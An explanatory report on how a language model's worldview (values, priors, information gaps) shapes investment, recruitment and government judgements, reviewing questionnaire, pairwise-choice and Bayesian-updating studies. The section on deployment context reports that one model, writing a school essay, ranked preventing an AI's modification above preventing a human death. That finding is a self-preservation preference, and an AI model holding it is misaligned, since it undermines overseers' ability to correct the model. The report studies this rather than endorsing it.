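# How a language model's worldview affects business forecasts, hiring assessments and policy analysis

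## What is a language model's worldview, and where does it enter a decision?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue or answer the text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Investment analysts, recruiters and government staff now use them to summarise documents, rank options and draft reports. No user spells out everything an answer depends on, so the answer rests partly on the model's default assumptions about what is true, what is likely and what matters. Together, these assumptions make up the model's *worldview*.

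Suppose an analyst who covers a cement maker asks a model whether the company's environmental record will affect its share price. The answer reads as one piece of analysis, but it mixes claims of fact, estimates of likelihood and judgements of importance. The claims of fact may be that the company emits more carbon per tonne than its rivals and that a regulator fined it two years ago. An estimate of likelihood may be that carbon prices will probably rise within five years. The judgements of importance are often implied by the order of the paragraphs or the choice of an adjective. The answer may treat emissions as central to the valuation or mention them only in a last line on other risks. It may also suggest that investors should accept a slightly lower return while the company cleans up its kilns.

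Any of these can change the result. Suppose a steep rise in the carbon price would cut the share value by 20%. An estimated 30% chance of that rise gives an expected loss of 6%, while a 60% chance gives 12%. That difference could turn a "buy" into a "hold" even though no fact about the company has changed.

"Emissions are important for this company" can mean that emissions will affect its profits, which is a forecast, or that investors ought to care about them whatever they do to profits, which is a value judgement. A chatbot's ordinary prose can easily blur the two meanings. Investor surveys use separate questions for each, and Li and Yu (2025) kept them separate when they put such questions to a panel of models in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*. (ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance criteria that investors use to judge companies.)

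### The terms

A model's *value orientation* is the part of its worldview that concerns what matters. It shows in how the model trades one good against another, such as returns against emissions, or speed of hiring against breadth of search. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in *Research: Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini a standard questionnaire psychologists use to profile human values. The models' answers generally stressed concern for others and for people at large, but differed on benevolence, self-direction and adherence to rules. The models tested were available before May 2025, and newer versions may have different profiles.

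A *prior* is what a model takes to be likely before it reads the evidence in the task. The term comes from probability theory, where the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear when carbon prices are about to rise as when they are not. A reader who initially thought a rise was 30% likely should move to about 46%, and one who started at 60% should move to 75%. They still disagree, although both have read the report correctly. A language model does not do this calculation, but its output can depend on a starting point in much the same way.

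An *information gap* is a set of relevant facts that a model lacks because its training text contained little or nothing about them. For example, the regulator may have fined the cement maker after the developer finished collecting text, or only the local press may have covered the case. The model's answer will then be too favourable to the company, even though no value judgement influenced it.

Finally, a *lean* is a consistent tilt of a model's outputs in one direction, whatever its cause. Value orientation, priors and information gaps could each explain a lean, and one set of answers will often be consistent with all three.

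A language model's worldview can be understood as a cause of its answers or as an interpretation that people place on them. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, using the word "perspective" for something close to a worldview. By this they mean a set of dispositions to answer in line with particular social, political, ethical or cultural biases. On the causal reading, which they adopt, the perspective helps to produce the answers, roughly as a colleague's politics might help to produce her advice. On the other reading, a conversation begins with many perspectives open and narrows them as it goes on. The choice of reading matters little to an analyst who has a tilted forecast, since the forecast is tilted either way. It does bear on how far a tilt found in one task will carry over to another, which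 has to be measured.

### When a lean is an error

Whether a regulator fined the cement maker is a question of fact, and a model that consistently gets such questions wrong is in error. Estimates of likelihood are harder to check because a single outcome proves little. A 60% chance that carbon prices will rise may have been a sensible estimate even if they stay flat. But over many forecasts, events given a 60% chance should happen about 60% of the time, and a model whose estimates are systematically off is also in error.

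A trade-off between goals may have no single right answer. For example, two pension funds with different members and mandates can reasonably differ on how much return to give up for lower emissions. If a model's drafts always assume that some sacrifice is acceptable, they contain no false statement, but they rest on a weighting that the fund's trustees may never have chosen. Any objection would then concern who had the authority to set that weighting.

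A gap between a model's answers and those of human professionals does not show which of them is wrong. If companies with poor environmental records do earn lower returns, a model that predicts this is more accurate than the fund managers who doubt it. Comparing a model with people can show that its answers lean one way, but we need data on outcomes to show that the lean is an error about facts or probabilities.

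### Where a worldview comes from

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, mostly from the web but also from books, academic writing and computer code. *Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review for industry, describes how developers filter this material using rules of thumb, classifiers that detect abusive text and measures of how predictable a passage is. According to the review, the choice of sources favours English-speaking, Western and affluent populations, and the filters narrow the range of voices further.

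Training text shapes a worldview fairly directly. If far more passages link emissions to financial risk than dispute the link, the model's default answer will link them too. Li and Yu suggest this as a likely reason for the weight that models give to environmental topics, since news reports, scientific assessments, regulators' statements and companies' own sustainability reports all discuss the long-run costs of environmental damage at length. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against any model's training text.

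*Post-training* comes next and shapes how a model answers and which answers it tends to give. Developers first train the model on example requests with good responses, which come from human writers, existing tests or other models. Then raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they chose. Zhao and colleagues object to the usual description of this as learning from "human preferences", because people differ in their values and the raters are often a rather uniform group. If raters tend to prefer answers about companies when those answers mention climate responsibility, the model can learn to mention it in response to valuation questions that no rater saw.

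Developers also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model judges draft answers against a list of principles, and the developer trains on those judgements. Broestl and colleagues give helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as typical commitments. They expect a perspective that a developer trains in deliberately to affect answers to a broad range of questions, and one that comes from an imbalance in the training text to affect only answers on the topics concerned. They base this on how training works and offer no measurements.

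Instructions given at run time are the last influence on a model's answer. The developer, or a firm that builds a product on the model, can place text ahead of the user's question to set a role, a tone or a limit, and users often never see it. When Li and Yu removed one line telling OpenAI's models to answer as an investor, the answers tilted further towards ESG, so a question asked without such instructions is not a neutral baseline.

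Most organisations control only a little of this. Broestl and colleagues point out that employees mostly work through a chat window that gives no access to the model's configuration, and that even the developer may not know what perspective a model has if nobody has tested for it. ESMA, the European Union's securities markets regulator, surveyed European securities firms for *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) and found that 81% of the uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) relied on commercial models. Almost half of the uses added retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Only 15% involved fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Retrieval can close an information gap, since the missing fine may be in the retrieved file. But it doesn't change how the model was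 trained, so a value orientation from post-training may well remain.

### Where output enters a decision

Output reaches a decision in a handful of forms, and the same forms recur in all three fields.

| Form of output | Investment research | Recruitment | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Main points of an earnings call | Digest of a résumé | Digest of responses to a consultation |
| Score | Tone of a central bank's statement | Match between a résumé and a job | Risk that a filing breaks the rules |
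| Ranking | Companies to study first | Shortlist | Policy options in order of merit |
| Draft | Research note | Job advertisement | Briefing paper |
| Recommendation | Buy, hold or sell | Interview or reject | Adopt, amend or drop |

A recommendation is the most visible of these and probably the easiest to challenge, because it states a conclusion. Summaries get less scrutiny. Condensing a ninety-minute earnings call into ten lines requires judging what was important, and an analyst who reads only those lines can't see what was left out. A match score of 82 out of 100 doesn't show how much came from a candidate's experience and how much from the name of their university. In rankings, a small lean matters most at the cut-off. If a recruiter has ten interview slots for two hundred applicants, a lean worth one point makes no difference to most of them, but an applicant it moves from tenth place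 to eleventh loses an interview.

How much the model's lean affects a decision depends on whether a person reviews the output. An analyst who receives a draft can check the figures and change the conclusion, so the lean affects the decision only to the extent that she doesn't correct it. When software rejects every applicant below 70 points, the lean affects the outcome directly. Many arrangements fall in between. If a recruiter opens only the top 20 of 200 files, the other 180 applicants are in effect rejected on the score alone.

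Full automation appears to be rare in finance. Firms in ESMA's survey classed 5% of their AI uses as highly autonomous, with the "human out of the loop". According to the news site The Stack, a 2024 Bank of England survey found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making, while 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. Both surveys cover all kinds of AI, including older statistical systems.

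### How much professionals use these models

In the third quarter of 2025, ESMA and national regulators collected 728 responses to a survey of firms' AI use. About 45% of the firms had no AI uses, even in development, whereas 96% of large firms used AI or planned to. The firms reported 836 uses, chiefly drafting and summarising, data processing, writing code, internal assistance and translation. Few involved core investment tasks, with 19 in portfolio optimisation, 10 in algorithmic trading and 2 in automated advice to clients. The survey was voluntary and its sample uneven, with 44% of responses from Portugal and Malta. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes ESMA's caution that the results do not necessarily represent all EU securities firms.

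The French markets regulator, the AMF, found higher adoption in a smaller group. In its report *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), 54% of 69 financial entities already had AI in production and another 36% were developing or trying it. Of the 106 uses they described in detail, only 1% applied directly to providing investment services. The AMF ran its questionnaire as part of the ESMA exercise, so the agreement between the two on what firms do with AI is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent surveys would be.

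Surveys of individual analysts are a little older, dating back to 2024. Christ, Kim and Yip (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, report on 190 analysts at brokers and investment banks. While 58% used AI at least "a little", average use was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifty-six of the analysts used it to summarise text and six to develop stock recommendations. In CFA Institute's *AI in Finance* (2026), 27% of respondents in analytical roles used generative AI to prepare research reports and 16% used it for industry and company analysis. Li and Yu ran a detector over 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 and found AI-written text in only 105, or 0.3%. Such a detector misses analysts who read a model's summary and then write in their own words, which Christ and colleagues' results suggest is the more common practice.

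All these figures probably understate use at the end of 2026. A low count of "core" uses is also weak evidence that a model's worldview has little influence on investment decisions. Regulators classify summarising and drafting as internal support, and the firms in the AMF's survey rated 63% of their uses as low in impact, but a summary is one of the places where readers most easily miss a judgement about what is important.

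The best recent figures on AI in recruitment come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, by SHRM, the American professional body for human resources (HR) staff. SHRM surveyed its research panel in December 2025 (the number of respondents is 1,908 in the report's text but 1,722 in its method note). AI was in use in HR at 39% of organisations, and at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27%, and the usual tasks were writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews. Of the respondents, 56% said their organisations do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed, which makes those organisations unlikely to notice a bias in their shortlists.

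There is less evidence about how governments use AI, because ESMA and the AMF counted firms, not public bodies. The AMF does say that it uses AI to detect fraud, monitor markets and automate the analysis of regulatory documents. When a regulator's software selects which passages of a supervised company's prospectus deserve an official's attention, it applies a standard of what is important, much as an analyst's summary of an earnings call does.

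## Can a model's worldview be measured, and does it stay the same from task to task?

A model's default assumptions are stored in billions of numerical settings, and researchers can so far translate only a small part of these into anything like a belief. An official therefore can't look up how a model decides what is important. Researchers mostly infer a model's assumptions from its answers. They give it questionnaires written for people, make it choose between pairs of outcomes, or show its ordinary answers to people of different politics and ask which way the answers lean. The resulting scores describe the model in general, but a bank or ministry needs to know how it leans in the notes, shortlists or briefings it drafts for them.

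### Questionnaires written for people

Loewen-Colón and colleagues gave nine models the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which consists of 57 one-sentence portraits. A typical portrait describes a person who thinks it is important to form her own views. Respondents rate how much each person described is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The questionnaire covers 19 values, with three portraits for each, and the score for a value is the average of its three ratings. Researchers usually subtract the respondent's average rating across all 57 portraits, because some people give high ratings to everything.

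The answers date from February 2025. Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek scored high on following rules, while Grok and Llama scored higher on self-direction. In Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*, an interview about the study, Loewen-Colón suggests Grok or Llama for brainstorming and the other three for fields such as pharmaceuticals. He also warns that the same prompt can produce different answers. His suggestion is a reasonable first guess, but a questionnaire can't support much more than that. A model that scores high on following rules may still skip a reporting rule when it drafts a drug-safety summary, and finding out would require checking a set of such drafts.

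One way to deal with unstable answers is to ask many more times. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, and most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Individual answers were much less stable. In a side test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji went with a tweet, and on more than half of the items their answers differed across five identical runs, even with the randomness set low. Predicting emojis is very different from judging values, but the result illustrates how a model's average can be stable while the answer a user gets from asking once varies.

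Political questionnaires have a worse record. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and have no neutral option. When the prompt didn't force a choice, three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers. Most earlier researchers had told the model to pick a side and then treated its choice as its own opinion.

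Röttger and colleagues also reworded the opening question in ten ways that kept its meaning, and tested the versions on the two models that complied most readily. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test's map. But GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and a change of wording could move a model further on the map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. These models are long out of date, so the numbers don't describe current ones. The recommendation to limit claims to particular applications, and to test whether the wording matters, still holds up well.

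The values a model appears to hold may also depend on the length of its answers, so a multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to the values in its research notes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) compares the value preferences inferred from short and long answers by five small open models and reports only a weak correlation between them. Larger current models may be more consistent.

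### Choices between pairs of outcomes

Asking a model to choose between two options avoids the need for a rating scale and prevents vague answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used such choices to test 23 models on a list of 500 outcomes. For example, a model might have to choose between "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers presented each sampled pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option. In this literature, to "prefer" an option means only to choose it more often.

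They then looked for a single scale that would reproduce these shares. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, because choices vary from one trial to the next. A comparison works like a draw from two bell curves, in which the higher draw wins:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. Software adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible.

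Suppose a model chooses a carbon tax over a fuel subsidy 84% of the time, and the subsidy over doing nothing 84% of the time. If σ² is 0.5 for every option, the tax lies one unit above the subsidy and two units above doing nothing. The scale then predicts that the model will choose the tax over doing nothing about 98% of the time. If the model does so only 60% of the time, no values of μ and σ can reproduce all three percentages.

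The better a single utility scale fits a model's choices, the more coherent those choices are. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. More capable models also had more similar utilities. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also tested the scale on open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, which is far better than chance, but the scale would still mispredict many answers.

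Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to calculate exchange rates between goods. They described the utility of N units of a good as a × ln(N) + b, and solved for the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. Such ratios are sensitive to small changes in b because the last step undoes a logarithm. If two goods share an a of 0.5, reducing the gap between their values of b from 1.15 to 0.7 lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 4:1.

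A scale fitted to a fixed list may also fail on cases outside it. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. One of these "ladders", shown on the project website, starts from a person being happy for ten minutes and runs down to a faint flicker of contentment and up to the most intense happiness of the person's life. The researchers compared every version with the same outside alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. A stronger version should win at least as often as a weaker one.

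The whole ladder kept its order in only 59.5% of comparisons, on average across 16 model set-ups. Size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, but letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering did. The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the seven rungs counts as a failure. Win rates did mostly rise from bottom to top, so both sets of findings can be right. Choices can have a clear overall direction and still be unreliable when the options are close together.

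In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they found that cycles in the models' preferences became rarer as capability rose. The models agreed less about work tasks than about types of question. The median rank correlation between two models, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.79 for types of question and around 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks from different industries. This is a reason to doubt that agreement on general questions carries over to work, although choosing a task is different from making judgements within it.

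Averages can also mislead by combining runs that rank the options differently. Suppose a model ranks three policy options A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Each run is consistent, but across all the runs A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that hidden sets of preferences like these cause some apparent incoherence. The mixture can also produce an average that looks stable. An official who asks for a ranking only once would get one of the orderings and wouldn't see that there are others.

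### Ratings of real answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested models on questions that people might actually ask, such as whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 contested topics and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the partisan slant of the answers without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations in total.

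*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Raters placed an Alibaba model's answer about the death penalty on the left. It contained arguments that abolition promotes fairness and shows that life is always valuable, but nothing about victims' families or deterrence. Much of the slant seems to come from these omissions, which would be hard to spot for a reader who doesn't already know the debate.

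This method covers ordinary prose, including its emphasis and tone, and doesn't assume that the model has a utility scale. But it measures perception, and as Hall acknowledges, people may see an accurate answer as slanted or a wrong one as balanced. All the raters were American, and a Polish or Brazilian panel might place the centre elsewhere.

These results also date quickly. In the first published results, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later run, which covered the major models available by late summer 2025, Grok came out furthest to the left and only Gemini had no noticeable lean. Hall and his co-authors also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. This is a problem for the tests of political even-handedness that developers publish, because those tests use models as graders. A short instruction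 to stay neutral reduced the perceived slant, so a score applies to a model together with its instructions. A company that adds its own instructions is using a combination that the raters didn't judge.

### What happens when the task changes

All these scores come from standalone questions, but professionals usually ask for a judgement as part of a larger task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference that larger task, which they call the *deployment context*, makes in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. Five models (two versions of Llama, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) made more than 1.2 million choices between two options. They answered questions either on their own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model reasoned within the task before choosing A or B.

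In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from life expectancy to which country has "better vibes". Changing the context produced a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons. On one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also tested rewording the question, which had a significant effect in 10% of cases, and varying the randomness setting, which had one in 5%. Changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of cases on that model too. A score that stays the same when the question is reworded can therefore still change when the task does.

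The other experiment repeated the approach of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. The broad order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings were least stable within subjective areas such as human life and animal welfare, and most stable for world events, which include nuclear war. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none when given only the question.

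Trade-offs between outcomes changed more across contexts than their rankings did. Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other for each pair of outcomes in all five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Comparing the extremes of five contexts exaggerates the typical change, which was a factor of 1.55 between two contexts. Even a shift of that size in the weight of emissions against returns, between a research note and a client letter, could reorder a list of investments. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently, by solving for quantities of equal utility, so these ratios don't show how far the ten-to-one figure for American and Japanese lives would move.

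The bare question also skewed the models' answers. All five ranked countries of the Global North higher with it than they did on average across the contexts. In the utility experiment, the bare question was the most unusual framing after the Reddit post. Yet most general scores come from bare questions, on the assumption that these show the model without outside influence.

None of the five contexts was a business, hiring or government task. Analyst reports and policy briefings follow stricter conventions than Reddit posts. Those conventions might make a model's judgements more consistent or shift them in a new direction, and the experiment gives little basis for guessing which. The experiment also cannot distinguish a change in what the model treats as important from a change in its prediction of what readers expect, though the distinction makes no immediate difference to the person who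 receives the draft.

### The language of the prompt and the role it sets

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in English and Chinese, using scales from cultural psychology. For example, they asked the models to rate the statement "I respect decisions made by my group". The answers gave more weight to the group and to the circumstances of a case in Chinese, and more to the individual and to formal logic in English. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes an example from the same study in which GPT, advising an insurer on its advertising, leaned towards a slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English.

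This finding has not held up well in newer models. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight of them, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, on more items. They found no overall effect of prompt language, only scattered shifts by single models on single tasks. They could not repeat the original study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. They also required the models to justify each answer. One of their tests told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages, which may have hidden a difference, since Lu and colleagues had found that such a role makes English answers more like Chinese ones.

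However, PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which the same model often showed different political leanings in Chinese and in English. The effect of language probably depends on the model and the subject, so a firm that drafts assessments in two languages would do better to compare a sample of them than to rely on either result.

Roles have a larger effect, at least on political tests. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave 200,000 invented personas to seven models that anyone can download, and had the models take the Political Compass Test in character. Across these personas, the smallest models' answers covered 14% to 35% of the test's map, and the largest models' answers covered up to 49%. As models become more capable, their values may thus become more coherent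 within one setting and also easier to shift by changing the setting. Many workplace prompts open with a role, such as "you are a cautious credit analyst", but the study used general personas, so how much such a role changes a credit assessment remains unknown.

### What a general score is worth for a particular task

General scores are most dependable for broad orderings, such as ranking the prevention of a nuclear war above a small payment, but few professional decisions depend on these. People tend to bring a model close decisions, such as choosing between two candidates with similar records, or between half a point of return and a modest cut in emissions. Measured preferences have proved least stable on fine distinctions that have no objective standard to settle them.

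An organisation can still use a score to decide what to check first. If raters find a model's answers on school vouchers left-leaning, an education ministry has good reason to check its briefings on vouchers before those on road maintenance. The ministry can't infer that the briefings lean by the same amount, or that they lean at all once its own instructions and documents are in the prompt. A general score that shows no lean is even less reassuring, because a model may look balanced on national politics and still give too much weight to, say, a famous employer on a résumé.

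A choice also mixes two parts of a worldview. A model may pick the carbon tax because it gives the climate a high weight, or because it expects the tax to work. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two by asking for the model's probabilities along with its decision, and then working out which costs would make that decision the best one. (Conjoint experiments, which vary several features of an option at once, estimate such weights for economic policy.)

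Suppose a model puts a borrower's chance of default at 10% and recommends refusing the loan. If it is minimising expected cost, it must treat a default as at least nine times as costly as turning away a good customer. If it had put the chance at 40%, the same refusal would imply a ratio of at least 1.5. A bank can compare both the probability and the ratio with its own loan records, but it couldn't do this with a score for benevolence.

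## How does a model's prior belief change a judgement that is meant to rest on evidence?

A model's estimate of whether a borrower will default depends on the loan file and on what the model thought likely before it had the file. A bank that compares these estimates with its own loan records is checking only the final result. A recommendation also depends on earlier steps. Suppose an analyst asks a model with a search tool whether to buy shares in a cement maker. The model has to find evidence and decide how much weight to give each item. If the analyst hasn't said what counts as a good investment, the model has to assume that too. It then chooses the small part of the material that will fit in a one-page answer and decides how to word it. The model's prior beliefs or values can affect every one of these steps.

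### The arithmetic

Only the weighing step has an exact rule, Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. That strength is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that buying the shares will turn out better than selling them, and the evidence is slightly against it, with a ratio of 0.7.

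A neutral model starts at 50%, or odds of 1. Contrary evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7, which lowers the probability to 41%, so the model recommends selling. A model that starts at 65% has odds of about 1.86. The same evidence lowers its odds to 1.3, or about 57%, so it recommends buying. If the evidence is strong enough to multiply the odds by 0.2, the neutral model falls to 17% and the other to 27%, and both recommend selling.

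A model that starts at 65% and a neutral one that starts at 50% give opposite recommendations whenever the likelihood ratio of the evidence is between 0.54 and 1. A model that starts at 80% disagrees with the neutral one over a wider range, from 0.25 to 1. More evidence narrows the gap, because the ratios of independent items multiply. Two items with ratios of 0.7 have a combined ratio of 0.49, which is enough to lower the 65% model's estimate to 48%.

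In these examples the prior affects only the starting odds, but it counts twice if it also affects how the model reads the evidence. If the model that favours buying treats the 0.7 item as 0.9, it ends at 63% instead of 57%.

### Looking for evidence

A model's judgement can also be skewed if it finds more of the evidence on one side than the other. Suppose ten documents bear on the cement maker, five favourable with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each and five unfavourable with a ratio of 1/1.3 each, so that they cancel out. A model that finds all the favourable documents but only three of the unfavourable ones reaches odds of 1.3² in favour of buying, a probability of 63%, even if it began neutral and read every document correctly.

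*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tracked this kind of selection in ten recent models. The researchers built small collections of documents about invented people and events, so the models could not rely on memory, and gave each model a question, a search tool and a limited number of steps. In some runs the user added a wrong guess and asked the model to check it. The guess lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, and the share of runs in which its searches found any evidence against the guess fell by 55.5 points. Qwen3-Next still found most of the contrary documents but opened them less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened them as often as it did without the guess but still became less accurate. The researchers detected no effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

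The wrong guess came from the user, so deference to the user could explain part of the result. When the models stated their own first hypothesis, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Also, the search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the wrong name returned documents containing it. An analyst who types "why is this company undervalued?" may get a similar result from a real search engine.

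A model's own guesses can narrow what it tests, too. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which the player sees three numbers, guesses the hidden rule behind them and proposes new triples to test the guess. All eleven model set-ups, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it. Those that proposed more triples that broke their guess tended to find the rule more often. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned before answering. Testing a triple that fits can still be useful, because it can expose a guess that is too broad, but most of the hidden rules here were broad.

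### Weighing it

Models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, and how close they come depends heavily on whether they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt gave the prior probabilities and all the information needed to calculate how strong each result was as evidence. When five open models had to answer immediately, their probabilities were far from correct. Three of the five were able to reason first, and when allowed to, they came close to the correct probabilities. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded once it could write and run code.

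An analyst's prompt rarely contains a prior or a likelihood ratio, so the model supplies these numbers itself, even when reasoning makes the calculation correct. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to check at least whether the model is consistent. The tester asks the model for its prior, the likelihood of the evidence and its conclusion, then calculates what the prior and likelihood imply and compares the result with the model's conclusion.

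How evidence is presented can also change its weight. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a one-line count of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin. The researchers then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved, to work out how many tosses the earlier evidence counted for. The answer should have been 64 in both cases, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the full record and from 9 to 151 for the one-line count. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 for both formats. If the same holds for company data, a model may give a table of ten years of profit margins more or less weight than a sentence that summarises them.

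The order of evidence can also affect a model's judgement. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judging a simulated court case gave different probabilities of conviction depending on whether strong or weak evidence came first. Order makes no difference under Bayes' rule, but telling the models to follow the rule did not remove the effect. Other people's opinions can also influence models. *Fin-Bias* (2026) reports that models' investment decisions moved towards the analyst ratings in the reports they read, even when the ratings were fake.

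A strong prior does not always determine the final judgement. In a test described in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model ignored its prior once the prompt contained experimental results. Its final estimate was 51%, but properly combining the prior with the results would have given 74%. By contrast, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models assigned a higher prior probability than people did to a man being a pilot, and that this led to higher final judgements.

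*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models count their prior beliefs twice. If a reasoner uses evidence correctly, its starting belief alone should not predict which way that belief will change. The researchers had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason through questions step by step. They used another model to rate the belief expressed at each stage, then measured how far the starting belief predicted the change. Bayes' rule requires a score of zero. A score of 0.1 means that on questions where a model starts 10 points higher, it moves up by one point more per step. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts of events, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for value-laden questions from an online debating forum.

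Set-ups with larger scores also made worse forecasts, which suggests that a positive score doesn't just mean that first answers are too cautious and reasoning rightly makes them firmer. The study tested how models reason without searching for new evidence, and all six models are now old.

### Equal arguments for buying and selling

A *balanced-evidence test* gives a model equally strong arguments on both sides. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, and a consistent choice should reveal the prior. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 index of large American companies for five years. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the arguments, each with a predicted rise or fall of exactly 5% in the share price. Six other models read equal numbers of buy and sell arguments and had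 to choose either buy or sell. Each model chose ten times per company, with the arguments in a new order each time.

A company's preference score is the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. Eight buys and two sells give 0.6, and so do two buys and eight sells. The score measures how consistent a model's decisions are, but not whether it favours buying or selling. Deciding by fair coin toss would give an average score of about 0.25, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

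| Model | Lowest to highest sector score | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.75–0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41–0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33–0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34–0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.32–0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

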